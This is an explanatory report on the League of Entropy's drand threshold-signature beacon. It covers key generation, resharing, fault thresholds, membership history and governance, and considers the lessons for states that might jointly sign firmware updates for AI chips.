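# Threshold signing networks run by several organizations: the League of Entropy and joint control of AI chip updates

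## What a jointly operated threshold network is

The League of Entropy is a group of companies, universities and foundations in several countries that has published random numbers as a free public service since 2019. It runs open-source software called drand (short for "distributed randomness"). Each number comes from a digital signature that the members make together, using a key that none of them holds in full. Each server in the network, or node, keeps one share of the key, and more than half of the nodes must cooperate to produce a signature.

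The operators, the organizations that run the nodes, do not answer to one another. Cloudflare, an American internet company, cannot order a university in Santiago to restart a server or install a patch. Whether such organizations can keep a shared signing key working for years matters to states that might want to sign updates for AI chips together. A treaty could require that the chips accept new firmware (the low-level software that controls a chip) only if several states had jointly signed it, so that no government could reprogram them alone. Like the League, the treaty's parties would then have to guard a key against any small group of its own holders and keep it usable when some holders fail or leave.

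### Beacons run by one party

A randomness beacon is a service that publishes unpredictable values at fixed intervals. Lotteries can use one, as can election officials picking ballots for an audit. Whoever runs the beacon could cheat. Cloudflare's *League of Entropy* (2019), the announcement that launched the group, gives the example of Eddie Tipton, information security director of the US Multi-State Lottery Association, who rigged a random number generator and won six times between 2005 and 2014. On most days, the generator took its starting value from a radioactive source and a Geiger counter. When the date, weekday and time matched conditions Tipton had hidden in the code, which usually happened once a year, it computed the starting value from seven variables he knew, leaving him a small pool of possible results to bet on.

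Before the League of Entropy, public beacons also required users to trust a single operator. Cloudflare's developer documentation describes the only earlier option as a centralized prototype at NIST, the US standards agency. Cloudflare's project page, *League of Entropy*, calls the League's beacon the first to be run jointly by several organizations.

Cloudflare, the Swiss technical university EPFL, the security firm Kudelski Security, the University of Chile, and Protocol Labs, the company behind the Filecoin storage network, founded the League in June 2019. Nicolas Gailly, a doctoral student at EPFL, had started writing drand in 2017. At launch the group had eight beacons, some of them run by individual researchers, and published a value every 60 seconds. The members treated the first year as an experiment. According to Protocol Labs' *Announcing the League of Entropy Mainnet Upgrade*,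 they held a key generation ceremony on 21 July 2020 to start a production network, which the League calls its mainnet. Filecoin became the first known production user (drand, 2020).

Much of the early publicity concerned the founders' sources of randomness. Cloudflare filmed a wall of lava lamps, and the University of Chile measured earthquakes. Cloudflare's node used the lamps for key generation, as Davidson explained in *Inside the Entropy*, and no new randomness enters after that. Romailler (2023), in *quicknet is live on the League of Entropy mainnet*, states that the original key generation and the round number (a round is one interval of the beacon) determine every later value. The League's daily work is therefore making signatures with a shared key on schedule, which is why its random number service can serve as evidence about jointly held signing keys.

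### Splitting a secret

Secret sharing divides a number into n shares so that any t of them recover it and any smaller set reveals nothing about it. The threshold is t, and the scheme is called "t-of-n". drand builds on Shamir's version, which relies on the fact that two points fix a straight line, three points fix a parabola, and in general t points fix a curve of degree t − 1.

Suppose the secret is 5, and any two of three nodes should be able to recover it. The secret is set as the height of a line at x = 0, and the line gets a random slope, say 3, so that q(x) = 5 + 3x. Node 1 receives q(1) = 8, node 2 receives 11 and node 3 receives 14. Any two nodes can draw the line and read its height at x = 0. Node 1 alone has only the point (1, 8), and a line passes through that point for every possible secret. Real systems do the same arithmetic modulo a very large prime, which makes all those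 candidate secrets equally likely.

For a general threshold, a dealer hides the secret s as the constant term of a polynomial whose other coefficients are random:

q(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₜ₋₁xᵗ⁻¹

and node i receives the share sᵢ = q(i). The recovery method, Lagrange interpolation, amounts to a weighted sum of any t shares:

s = Σ λᵢsᵢ

The weight λᵢ is the product of j/(j − i) over all the other participating nodes j. It depends only on which nodes take part, so anyone can compute it. For nodes 1 and 2 in the example, the weights are 2 and −1, which give 2·8 − 11 = 5. For nodes 2 and 3, they are 3 and −2, which give 3·11 − 2·14 = 5 again.

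Secret sharing alone is not enough for a group whose members distrust one another, because a dealer has to know the secret to split it. drand has no such dealer. Its nodes run a distributed key generation protocol, in which they jointly create shares of a key that nobody ever holds whole. They never reassemble the shares to sign, because the signature scheme lets them combine signatures instead.

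### Signing with shares

A digital signature lets anyone with a public key check that the holder of the matching private key signed a message. drand uses the BLS signature, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham. Boldyreva presented the threshold version in *Threshold Signatures, Multisignatures and Blind Signatures Based on the Gap-Diffie-Hellman-Group Signature Scheme*.

BLS works with points on an elliptic curve. One can add such points and multiply them by whole numbers, but nobody knows a feasible way to run the multiplication backwards and find the multiplier. A hash function H turns the message m into a point H(m). The signer multiplies that point by the private key s to get the signature, σ = s·H(m). The public key is S = s·g₂, where g₂ is a fixed point that everyone knows. The check relies on a pairing, a function e that takes two points and obeys the rule e(aP, bQ) = e(P, Q)ᵃᵇ. A verifier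 accepts the signature if

e(H(m), S) = e(σ, g₂)

For a genuine signature both sides equal e(H(m), g₂)ˢ, so the verifier confirms that s went into σ without learning s.

In the threshold version no node has s. Node i multiplies H(m) by its own share and broadcasts the result, σᵢ = sᵢ·H(m), which is its partial signature. As drand's *Cryptography* sets out, other nodes can test each partial signature against a public value that belongs to node i, and so they can throw out a faulty contribution before it spoils the result. Once someone has t valid ones, the weights from the previous section do the rest:

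Σ λᵢσᵢ = Σ λᵢsᵢ·H(m) = s·H(m) = σ

In the small example, nodes 1 and 2 would broadcast 8·H(m) and 11·H(m), which combine to give 2·8·H(m) − 11·H(m) = 5·H(m). Nodes 2 and 3 would get the same result from 3·11·H(m) − 2·14·H(m) = 5·H(m). Any t nodes produce the same signature because all the shares lie on one curve, which has only one value at zero.

As a result, a verifier needs only a single group public key S and can ignore who the members are, even after the membership changes. Nobody can try different subsets of signers to get a more favourable random number, since every subset yields the same one. Many other schemes lack this property. ECDSA, a common one, needs a fresh random value for each signature, so one message can have many valid signatures. A drawback for anyone who wants accountability is that the finished signature doesn't show which nodes made it. An outsider would have to see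 the partial signatures to find out.

The nodes do not need a leader to run this, which Kudelski Security's *drand and the League of Entropy is LIVE* (2019) gives as a reason for choosing BLS. Each node sends out its partial signature, collects those of the others, and stops when it has enough. An outside observer who collects t partial signatures can also combine them.

### From signatures to a beacon

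drand divides time into rounds of fixed length and numbers them from the network's start, so that anyone with a clock can work out the current round. When a round begins, each node computes a message by a fixed rule and broadcasts its partial signature on it. Nobody proposes the message and nobody approves it. As soon as t partial signatures are available, the nodes combine them, check the result against the group public key and publish it. The random value for the round is a hash of the signature.

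drand's *Concepts*, the protocol's specification, gives two rules for the message. In chained mode the nodes sign a hash of the previous round's signature followed by the current round number. In unchained mode they sign a hash of the round number alone. The League's original network, called default, is chained and produces a value every 30 seconds. A newer one, quicknet, is unchained and produces one every 3 seconds; the League launched it on the same nodes in August 2023. drand's *Getting Started* lists one more unchained network, evmnet, which uses a different curve to suit Ethereum-type blockchains.

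Dropping the chain lets a user verify one value without any record of earlier ones. It also makes the message for a round next year known now, though its signature is not. *tlock* (2023) uses this to encrypt a file so that it can be read only once the League signs a chosen future round.

Romailler argues that chaining the signatures does not make the beacon safer, and the algebra supports this. Chaining stops people with fewer than t shares from writing down next year's message today, but anyone who has t shares can compute s and then generate all the future rounds offline, far faster than the network would. The secrecy of both chained and unchained beacons therefore depends on how many shares one party can gather.

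### How many nodes can forge, and how many can stop the network

Two numbers follow from n and t, and they govern everything that a threshold network can and cannot survive.

- Any t nodes that collude can forge. They can produce every signature that the whole group could produce, at any time and without telling the others. An attacker who has stolen t shares can do the same.
- Any n − t + 1 nodes that are absent or unwilling can stop the network, because they leave only t − 1 behind. Such a set of nodes is a blocking group.

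In an October 2023 post, Romailler gave the League's threshold as 12 of 22 nodes, so twelve colluding nodes could forge a signature and eleven absent ones could stop the beacon. Elsewhere in the post he counts 23 nodes, and with a threshold of 12, stopping the beacon would then also take twelve. drand's *Security Model* describes an attacker who knocks "at least a threshold" of nodes offline, which slightly overstates the number needed, since eleven are enough at 12 of 22.

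The number of shares needed to forge a signature and the number that must be withheld to stop signing always add up to n + 1, so a group of fixed size can make forgery harder only by making stoppage easier. The League has balanced the two quite differently over time. Kudelski Security reported that the 2019 network used t = n − 2 and so tolerated at most two failed nodes. If each of the eight launch beacons held one share, the threshold was 6.

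| Network | Nodes (n) | Threshold (t) | Can forge | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| League at its launch, June 2019 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| League in October 2023 | 22 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| 22 nodes under the 2019 rule (hypothetical) | 22 | 20 | 20 | 3 |

The operators of a growing network would not want to keep the early rule because, as the last row shows, they would have nearly three times as many machines to look after and three failures would still halt the network.

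drand does limit the choice in one direction. Its specification demands that t exceed half of n. With that rule, any two groups large enough to sign must have at least one node in common, so the network cannot split into halves that each sign without the other. The rule also implies that n − t + 1 is never larger than t. Stopping a drand network never takes more nodes than forging its signatures, and usually takes fewer. Both numbers count nodes, too, and an operator that runs several nodes counts several times.

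An attacker can also gain an advantage without reaching either number. In the example with 22 nodes and a threshold of 12, an attacker could run one node and knock ten others offline, leaving eleven honest nodes, one short of the threshold. When those nodes broadcast their partial signatures, the attacker can privately add its own, learn the random value before anyone else, and decide when the others see it. drand's security documentation describes this attack.

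Stoppage and forgery differ most in what happens afterwards. According to drand's specification, when a beacon halts, the nodes keep broadcasting their partial signatures for the missing round. Once t of them are back, they produce the missed rounds as fast as they can until they reach the current one. Users who needed a value at a particular minute get it late, but the halt does not compromise the key.

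A network cannot recover from forgery in this way. For a beacon, the damage is limited because each message has only one valid signature, so colluders can learn future values early but cannot change them. With firmware, they could also choose the message, so that limit would not apply. Anyone who has held t matching shares has the key for as long as the group uses it. Resharing, in which the nodes issue new shares of the same key, cannot take it back. Resharing helps only before a thief has t shares, because new shares do not combine with old ones and the thief must start again. For this reason, drand recommends frequent resharing, even when the nodes stay the same.

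## How the shared key is created and passed to new members

drand uses two forms of one protocol to create a key and to pass it on. In a fresh key generation, the nodes start with nothing. In a resharing, they start from their existing shares, and the new group can include newcomers, leave out former members or have a different threshold.

### Creating a key without a trusted dealer

The cryptographer Torben Pedersen devised the protocol that drand uses, in which every node acts as a dealer instead of just one. Each node splits its own random secret among all the nodes, and the group's secret is the sum of these secrets.

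Node i begins as a single dealer would, by hiding its own secret a₀ in a polynomial fᵢ whose other coefficients, a₁ to aₜ₋₁, are random. It then sends every other node j the value fᵢ(j), encrypted so that only j can read it. Once every node has done this, node j adds the values it has received to its own value, fⱼ(j). The total is its share of the group's key.

This example uses three nodes and a threshold of two. The arithmetic is modulo 17, so only the remainder after division by 17 counts. For instance, 25 becomes 8.

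| Dealer and its polynomial | Value for node 1 | Value for node 2 | Value for node 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node 1: 4 + 10x | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| Node 2: 7 + 6x | 13 | 2 | 8 |
| Node 3: 11 + 4x | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| Total (the node's share) | 8 | 11 | 14 |

The three polynomials add up to 22 + 20x, which is 5 + 3x modulo 17. This is the line from the earlier example of secret sharing, with the same shares of 8, 11 and 14, but now no dealer knows the 5. Node 1 knows its own 4 and one point on each of the other two lines, but those lines could have any value at x = 0, so it can't work out the 5.

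A dishonest dealer could spoil the result by sending values that do not lie on one polynomial of the right degree. Different sets of nodes would then recover different secrets. To rule this out, each dealer also broadcasts a commitment to every coefficient, which is the coefficient times the fixed point g₂: A₀ = a₀·g₂, A₁ = a₁·g₂ and so on. With a prime of realistic size, nobody can feasibly work back from a commitment to the coefficient. Node j can nevertheless test the value it received:

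fᵢ(j)·g₂ = A₀ + j·A₁ + … + jᵗ⁻¹·Aₜ₋₁

Cloudflare's *Setup Phase* attributes this check to Feldman. In its example, node 3 received 8 from node 2, whose commitments are 7·g₂ and 6·g₂. Node 3 computes 7·g₂ + 3·6·g₂ = 25·g₂, which equals 8·g₂, so the value passes the check.

Every node then broadcasts whether the value it received from each dealer is valid. In drand's specification, a value counts as invalid until its recipient confirms it. A dealer that faces a complaint must publish the disputed value unencrypted, and all the nodes check it against the dealer's commitments. If it passes, the dealer remains in the process and the node that complained uses the published value. If it fails, or the dealer doesn't respond, the other nodes leave that dealer's polynomial out of the sum. Publishing the value reveals little, because a node that complained falsely already had it, and a dealer that sent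 an invalid one was already dishonest.

The nodes add the first commitments of all remaining dealers to get the group public key. In the example this is 4·g₂ + 7·g₂ + 11·g₂ = 22·g₂ = 5·g₂. The sum equals s·g₂, although no node has computed s. The nodes also derive each share's public value from the other commitments and later use it to test partial signatures.

Even fewer than t colluding nodes can influence which key the group generates. Suppose an attacker runs two nodes. One complains about the other, and the accused node waits until it has seen everyone's commitments before deciding whether to answer. Its polynomial counts only if it answers, so the attacker can choose between two public keys, but doesn't learn the secret behind either. drand's developers rely on a published proof that this kind of bias doesn't harm digital signatures. They acknowledge in the security documentation that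 nobody has strictly extended the proof to the mathematical assumption behind threshold BLS, but they believe that it carries over.

### Late messages and split groups

Pedersen's protocol assumes that a message from a working node always arrives within a fixed time, so drand sets a deadline for each phase. In the specification's example, each phase lasts 30 seconds. Nodes send their deals at the start and their verdicts after 30 seconds. After 60 seconds they either compute their shares or, if a node has complained, wait one more phase for the accused dealers to answer. A node moves on before the deadline if it has received messages from all the others. The nodes' clocks have to agree to within about a second.

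The other nodes cannot distinguish a slow node from one that refuses to take part. If a node's deals arrive too late, the others leave its polynomial out of the sum, which does not harm the key. If it fails to receive or confirm its values in time, it may be left out of the final group and have no share. In resharing, a new member qualifies only if it has a valid value from every dealer whose deals are counted.

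drand suggests that operators look at the final list of members after a ceremony and decide whether to run it again. That does not always happen quickly. McClurg (2024), in *Post-mortem following testnet outage on 21st of February*, describes a resharing on the League's test network in May 2023 in which two of twelve nodes failed to complete the protocol because of known bugs. The network had held no further resharing by the following February, so it ran for nine months with ten working nodes at most.

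The protocol also assumes that every node receives the same broadcast, which drand does not strictly guarantee. A malicious dealer could send different commitments to each half of the nodes, with values that match each set. Each half's checks would pass, but the halves would compute different public keys, and neither would have enough nodes to sign alone. A beacon's operators would notice within a round or two, because no random value would appear, and would then repeat the ceremony. Outsiders can also detect the mismatch by comparing the public keys that the nodes publish. A group that signed only a few firmware updates a year would not have this regular test, so it would be wise to make a trial signature before anyone relied on the new shares.

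### The ceremony as operators run it

The League calls a scheduled key generation or resharing a ceremony. One node, the coordinator (drand calls it the leader), sets the terms and starts the ceremony.

In version 1 of the software, the operators had to be at their machines at the same time. According to drand's *Deployment*, the coordinator's operator set up a resharing by entering the expected number of nodes, the new threshold and a password the members had agreed beforehand. The other operators entered the coordinator's address and the same password, and newcomers also needed a file describing the current group. Once the expected number of nodes had contacted the coordinator, it sent everyone a list of the members and their public keys and started the protocol.

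The members had to trust the coordinator with this list. A dishonest coordinator could have added its own nodes, and with t of them it would have held the key. drand's security documentation therefore assumes that the coordinator is fully honest while drawing up the list. Once the protocol starts, the coordinator is a participant like any other and learns nothing about the other nodes' shares.

A single late operator could hold up everyone else. During a testnet resharing on 29 July 2020, drand's team reported that it was waiting for all partners to start the process, and the resharing did not finish within the scheduled window. As the membership spread across time zones, some people had to get up very early or stay up past midnight. McClurg wrote of "ceremony fatigue" after several ceremonies in late 2023. Some operators again ran out of time at the testnet ceremony that the team aborted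 in February 2024.

Version 2, which came out in June 2024, separates people's consent from the cryptographic protocol. According to drand's *Command-line Tools*, a resharing goes as follows:

1. The coordinator draws up a proposal that lists the nodes joining, remaining and leaving. It also sets the new threshold and a time limit, which is 24 hours unless the coordinator chooses another.
2. Members who are remaining inspect the proposal and accept or reject it. Newcomers signal their agreement with a separate command to join. Members who are leaving have no vote.
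3. The coordinator looks at the answers and gives the command to execute. Only then do the nodes deal, check and combine values as described above.
4. If something is wrong with the proposal, the coordinator can abort instead, and the nodes go back to the last state that they completed.

When a new network creates its first key, every operator is new, so there are no existing members to vote. An operator who objects to the terms switches their node off.

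McClurg expected the League to give members about a week to respond, so that nobody would have to be awake at a set hour. The operators' nodes still have to be online when the coordinator gives the command to execute, because the protocol that follows has the same deadlines as before. On 20 September 2024, drand's *Testnet* (2024) announced an asynchronous ceremony of this kind to create a new test network "over the course of the next week". drand's *Mainnet* (2024) records that the drand team updated its three mainnet nodes to version 2.0.4 five days later.

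A rejection does not stop a ceremony in version 2. drand's code documentation advises the coordinator to abort and propose new terms after a rejection, but the coordinator decides whether to do so. Operators who want to prevent a resharing have to keep their nodes from dealing, and they can be sure of preventing it only if a blocking group of old holders does this. Members of a treaty group would probably want a firmer rule, such as one that prevents nodes from executing until a set number of parties have accepted.

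The software does check that the proposal lists every current node as either remaining or leaving, and that the coordinator is not among those leaving. It also requires the new group to have at least as many nodes as the old threshold, so a 12-of-22 network cannot shrink below twelve nodes in one ceremony. Until a fix in February 2025, these checks did not stop one member's node from issuing commands, including acceptance, on behalf of another's, as McClurg (2025) explains in *drand v2.0 security post-mortem*.

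### A new key in July 2020

Key generation for the League's production network began on 22 July 2020 at 14:43 UTC, and the team reported success at 15:24, according to the log that drand (2020) kept during the event. Protocol Labs dates the ceremony to 21 July, the day it shut down its node on the old network. The new network had nine nodes and a threshold of five.

The League restarted the beacon from scratch under a new key instead of resharing the old one, and it admitted new members and upgraded the software at the same time. The team had warned users a week ahead that the network would be down until the work was done and that Protocol Labs' access points would change. Users who had stored the old public key could not use it to check the new network's values.

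A young network with no production users can manage such a break, but doing so becomes harder once applications have the public key built into their code. That difficulty is drand's main stated reason for resharing.

### How resharing keeps the key the same

Resharing works like key generation, except that each dealer uses its existing share as the constant term instead of a random number. Suppose the old group has threshold t and secret s, node i holds share sᵢ, and the new group will have threshold t′.

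Each old holder i who takes part picks a polynomial gᵢ with t′ coefficients. The constant term is sᵢ, and the rest are random. It sends the value gᵢ(j) to each new member j. The new member then combines the values from t old holders, using the weights λᵢ that those holders would use to recover the secret:

s′ⱼ = Σ λᵢgᵢ(j)

To see why this works, combine the dealers' polynomials in the same way and call the result Q(x) = Σ λᵢgᵢ(x). New member j's share is Q(j), so all the new shares lie on one polynomial with t′ coefficients. At x = 0 it has the value

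Q(0) = Σ λᵢgᵢ(0) = Σ λᵢsᵢ = s

The new shares therefore belong to the same secret as the old ones, and nobody has had to put the secret together.

The three nodes in the example hold shares 8, 11 and 14 of the secret 5. To pass the key to four new members, holders 1 and 3 act as dealers. Holder 1 chooses the polynomial 8 + 2x and holder 3 chooses 14 + 5x. Their weights are 3/(3 − 1) = 3/2 and 1/(1 − 3) = −1/2. Modulo 17, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 9, because 2·9 = 18 = 1. The weights are therefore 27 = 10 and −9 = 8.

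| New member | Value from holder 1 | Value from holder 3 | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 10·10 + 8·2 = 14 |
| 2 | 12 | 7 | 10·12 + 8·7 = 6 |
| 3 | 14 | 12 | 10·14 + 8·12 = 15 |
| 4 | 16 | 0 | 10·16 + 8·0 = 7 |

The new polynomial is 10·(8 + 2x) + 8·(14 + 5x) = 192 + 60x, or 5 + 9x modulo 17. Its slope differs from that of 5 + 3x, but both polynomials equal 5 at x = 0. New members 1 and 2 can check this by combining their shares, 14 and 6, with weights 2 and −1, which gives 2·14 − 6 = 22, or 5 modulo 17. If someone combined node 1's old share, 8, with member 2's new share, 6, they would get 2·8 − 6 = 10 instead of 5.

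The example uses straight lines, and therefore a threshold of two, for simplicity. drand would not allow that threshold among four nodes because it requires more than half. For a threshold of three, both dealers would add a random x² term, and the rest of the calculation would stay the same. A group can raise or lower its threshold this way without changing the public key.

New members have to take two steps that a fresh key generation doesn't require. First, they check that each dealer used its existing share, because a random number in its place would change the secret. To do this, they compute sᵢ·g₂ from the old group's public commitments and compare it with the dealer's first commitment. Second, they must all combine values from the same dealers, or their shares would lie on different polynomials. drand ensures this by having everyone use the first t valid dealers in numerical order.

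The number of commitments also matters. Suppose holder 3 dealt 14 + 5x + x¹⁰. Every value would pass the check against the commitments, but the new polynomial would also have an x¹⁰ term, so recovering the secret would take eleven shares when only four exist. Trail of Bits' *Breaking the shared key in threshold signature schemes* (2024) points out that one dishonest dealer could use this method to make a shared key permanently unusable in most resharing schemes of this type. drand's specification guards against it by rejecting any dealer whose list of commitments is not exactly the right length. In an audit of other key generation software, however, Trail of Bits found that new nodes did not validate the commitments during a resharing.

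### A group below its threshold cannot repair itself

At least t old holders must contribute to the sum that gives the new shares, because the weights cannot recover s from fewer. If only holder 3 were left in the example, it could split its share of 14 among any number of newcomers, but they could not recover the secret, 5. According to drand's security documentation, at least t of the old nodes and t′ of the new ones must be online and honest during the resharing.

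A network with too few nodes left to sign therefore cannot replace the missing ones either. It has to reshare while it can still sign. If eleven nodes in a 12-of-22 network disappear, the remaining eleven cannot admit a twelfth member. They can only wait for a missing node to return or start again with a new key.

Treaty parties would face the same limit. If enough of them left to block signatures, the remaining parties could not replace them, even if the treaty allowed it. But any t holders can reshare the key to a group of their choice without the others' consent. A clause requiring unanimous consent to new members would bind the parties legally, but the cryptography would not enforce it.

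### The resharings on record

drand's logs from 2020 show that getting a share to every intended node was harder than keeping the beacon running. On the testnet, drand (2020) planned for eleven nodes on 16 July and ended up with nine after two members ran into problems. Four days later, drand (2020) expected nine and got eight. Neither ceremony interrupted the beacon.

The mainnet had similar trouble. On 23 September 2020, the League tried to admit Tierion, a blockchain company, and two groups at EPFL called C4DT and DEDIS. drand's *Mainnet Q3/2020 onboarding ceremony* (2020) reports that the first attempt left some nodes without their shares. The operators ran further ceremonies that afternoon, and the beacon worked throughout the process. After a little over three hours, all the members were contributing except Tierion, whose nodes could not join.

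By December the mainnet had 18 nodes, twice as many as in July. On 9 December the League tried to expand it to 22, with a threshold of 12, to bring in Tierion and the Quantum Resistant Ledger (QRL), a blockchain project. The attempt failed within an hour because of a bug, according to drand's *Mainnet resharing ceremony* (2020), but the beacon was unaffected because the 18 nodes kept signing with their old shares. In drand, the new group takes over only at a set time after a successful resharing, so a failed attempt leaves the existing group in place.

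The League tried again on 16 December. The ceremony started at 16:00 UTC and ended 37 minutes later, according to a second drand log with the same title. The log does not confirm the final number of nodes, but QRL joined that day, according to Romailler's *The League of Entropy welcomes Quantum Resistant Ledger*.

The number of rounds supports the claim that the key survived these changes. If the League had generated a new key in the autumn, it would have started a new chain and the count would have begun again. At one value every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, a network takes 347 days to reach a million. A count that started on 22 July 2020 would therefore get there in early July 2021, and drand (2021) reported passing a million on 7 July.

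Evidence of mainnet resharings since then is mostly indirect. A new member can get a share of an existing key only through a resharing, and Romailler wrote that the League admitted members every quarter. In October 2023, drand's *quicknet is live* (2023) put the network at 23 nodes, one more than planned for December 2020. In February 2024, McClurg announced a mainnet ceremony on version 1.5.9 to prepare for the move to version 2. In March 2025, the League of Entropy (2025) welcomed ZKV, a company that works on cryptographic proofs. None of this establishes when the ceremonies took place or how many nodes finished them with working shares. At the end of February 2026, drand's status page showed the mainnet in full operation and listed no incidents for the preceding two weeks.

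Users cannot tell from the beacon's random values when the operators last refreshed their shares. They need the group's records to check whether it follows drand's advice to reshare often.

### Old shares that nobody can prove gone

Creating new shares does not change the old ones. After the resharing in the example, former holders 1 and 3 can still combine their shares, 8 and 14, using their weights of 10 and 8, to get 10·8 + 8·14 = 192 = 5. They would then have the whole key and could sign anything under the same group public key as the new members.

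drand's documentation makes narrower claims that are correct but easy to misread. One is that a single party gains nothing by keeping its old share. This holds for one party, and indeed for any number below the old threshold, but not for t of them. Another is that the new group will not accept a partial signature made with an old share. Former holders don't need its acceptance, because t of them can produce a finished signature on their own, and anyone who checks it against the group public key will find it valid.

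Raising the threshold doesn't protect the key from old shares either. In July 2020, nine nodes created the key of the League's first production network, and any five could use it. The League later raised the threshold to 12, but five of the original nine shares could still recover the key. The key is safe from that first group only if at least five of the nine nodes have destroyed every copy of their shares, including backups. Each resharing adds another set of old shares that the operators need to destroy, and each set has its own threshold.

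Operators also have a good reason not to destroy their old shares too early. The beacon survived the failed ceremony of 9 December because the nodes had kept their working shares. A careful operator will wait until the new group has shown that it can sign, and must then remember to delete the old share.

Outsiders cannot verify that an operator has deleted a share, because signing only proves that a node has the share. A share is a 32-byte number, and drand has a command that prints it on the operator's screen, so an operator could copy it to another disk or write it on paper.

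The League can accept this partly because its members have little to gain from conspiring. Former treaty parties would have more to gain, since with t matching shares they could sign firmware for other countries' chips. A state that left on its own could do little with one old share unless the threshold was very low. The risk would come from several states that had once held shares in the same group and later formed a bloc, or from an intelligence service that collected old shares from poorly guarded backups. Inspectors could watch technicians wipe a machine, but they could not rule out an earlier copy. To be certain of excluding former holders, the remaining parties would have to generate a new key and get every chip to stop accepting the old one.

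## Who holds the shares, and how members join and leave

Old shares are dangerous only if enough holders combine them, so it matters which organizations have been in the League and when. The public record is incomplete because the League announces arrivals in blog posts and press releases but mostly doesn't mention departures. It also tends to leave old member totals on its web pages.

### Membership since 2019

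Besides the five founding organizations, Cloudflare credits three individuals: Nicolas Gailly, Philipp Jovanovic and Ludovic Barman. If each of the three ran a beacon, that would account for the eight beacons at launch. In August 2020 the League of Entropy (2020) named nine more organizations: University College London (UCL), EPFL's Center for Digital Trust (C4DT), the academic cryptocurrency initiative IC3, the Ethereum Foundation, the privacy non-profit Emerald Onion, the Portuguese hosting company PTisp, and three blockchain companies, ChainSafe, cLabs and Tierion.

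| Date | Organizations | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | 5 | The founders start the League |
| August 2020 | 14 | Nine organizations join |
| December 2020 | 15 | QRL joins |
| September 2021 | 16 | ZenGo, a cryptocurrency wallet company, has joined |
| March 2023 | 17 | StorSwift, IPFSForce and Automata Network have joined; IC3 and ZenGo have apparently left |
| November 2025 | "over twenty" | The League's directory has 24 entries |
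| July 2026 | 15 | The League's partner page gives this total, without a date |

The two departures explain why drand's *fastnet sunsetting dates are set* calls Automata the seventeenth member rather than the nineteenth. In September 2021 drand (2021) named 16 members, and drand's *new members* then welcomed StorSwift, IPFSForce and Automata, in that order. A later version of the 2021 post still gives the total as 16 but names only 14 organizations, omitting IC3 and ZenGo without explanation. Adding the three newcomers to those 14 makes 17.

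drand dates Tangle Network's arrival to July 2024 and those of the Lucerne University of Applied Sciences and Arts and ZKV to March 2025. Two more universities followed in July 2025, Chengdu University of Information Technology, as Randamu (2025) announced, and the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya (UPC) in Barcelona, according to another release by Randamu (2025). Randamu was the company that Protocol Labs formed out of its drand team. It had its own page in the League's directory, and it is the one participant whose exit has a stated reason: Randamu shut down in February 2026 because it could not raise enough money.

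An announcement that an organization has joined does not show that it holds a share of the mainnet key. Tierion was on the August 2020 list but still had no share in early December. The two university announcements of July 2025 mention a drand node but not whether it runs on the mainnet or the testnet.

### Is the League down to 15 members?

drand's *Join us as a partner!*, as it stood in July 2026, describes a coalition of 15 independent organizations. If that number and the directory's 24 entries counted the same thing, nine organizations would have left in eight months. They probably don't. The directory covers organizations that host nodes or relays (servers that pass on finished values and hold no share) on any of the League's networks. The partner page separates mainnet members from testnet members and alumni, so 15 could be the mainnet group alone.

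The total of 15 could also be out of date. In September 2025 an older version of the page still gave the total as 16, as drand had done four years earlier. The only dated list with 15 names is from December 2020, when the QRL Foundation (2020) named 14 fellow members. Somebody evidently changed 16 to 15, which is weak evidence that the count is somewhat more likely to be recent than outdated. Cloudflare's list doesn't settle the question. In July 2026 it had 18 names, including KEN Labs, for which drand published no welcome post, but none of the organizations that joined in 2024 or 2025.

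### How an organization joins

An applicant fills in a form or writes to the League's mailing list, and one of the members replies. Applicants need experience running critical infrastructure. They start on the testnet, where they are expected to prove they can run a node reliably before moving to the mainnet. The League "evaluates, votes on, and onboards new members quarterly", according to drand's *QRL joins The League of Entropy* (2021). A successful candidate receives its share at the next mainnet resharing. Karma HQ's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance* lists one resharing per quarter for 2026, so a candidate who just missed a ceremony would wait about three months.

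The League does not publish a minimum testnet period or uptime requirement. Drand's developers also try out new software on the testnet, and known bugs caused the two nodes that dropped out there in May 2023 to fail. Members who judge a candidate by its testnet record therefore have to separate the operator's mistakes from software bugs.

The random numbers are free to everyone, so members get no privileged access to them. Randamu nevertheless listed access to secure randomness first among the benefits to both universities. It also named contact with cryptographers abroad and more credible research results. Research groups have a reason to join, because running a node gives them practical experience with a threshold system, but a group loses little by dropping out if its project ends or its engineer leaves.

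### What operators have to do

The hardware for a node is cheap. drand recommends a server comparable to the smallest machines that Amazon rents out, with 8 GB of memory, 32 GB of storage and a connection of 1 megabit per second. Looking after it takes more effort:

- The node must be isolated from the public internet. A dedicated firewall admits connections only from the other nodes and from approved relays.
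- Relays serve the public and must run on separate machines, so that a flood of requests does not reach the node.
- Administrators log in through an intermediate server with two-factor authentication, and keep their login keys on a physical device protected by a PIN.
- Operators send logs to an outside service and set alerts for logins, reboots and crashes. The League should be able to read the node's performance data.
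- A known group of people must be reachable, and they must tell the other operators immediately if someone breaks in.

drand also tells operators not to distribute their values through a content delivery network run by another member, and gives Cloudflare as the example. Otherwise a fault at Cloudflare could take down other members' public access points along with its own.

Two of drand's recommendations are too weak for a firmware key. It recommends keeping administrators' login keys on a separate physical device, but for the node's own files it recommends only an encrypted disk. Disk encryption protects the files if the machine is stolen, but not if an intruder gets in while it is running. drand also recommends that operators back up their key folder before each network event. This is sensible because they could otherwise lose a working share if a ceremony fails, but it also creates another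 copy of the old share just before the resharing that is supposed to make it obsolete.

The League describes all this as guidelines and recommendations, with a few firm "musts". Its pages for applicants don't mention inspecting or auditing operators. The other members can see whether a node sends valid partial signatures on time, but they can't tell remotely whether its disk is encrypted.

### Votes and expulsion

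The League's membership pages do not specify whether an organization with three nodes has one vote or three, what majority a candidate needs, or how many members must vote. They also do not provide for expelling a member.

Members hold some votes on the messaging service Slack. When Protocol Labs spun off its drand team as Randamu, Romailler, McClurg and colleagues told members in *Announcing Randamu!* that Protocol Labs planned to keep its nodes and have Randamu maintain them. They also expected Randamu to keep coordinating the network, and promised a vote on this in a channel called "loe-governance". Members were deciding on a plan that the two companies had already agreed on.

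In practice, any t holders can exclude a member by resharing the key without it. Custom determines whether they should first hear the member's side or give a reason. No expulsion appears in the announcements drand has collected since 2019.

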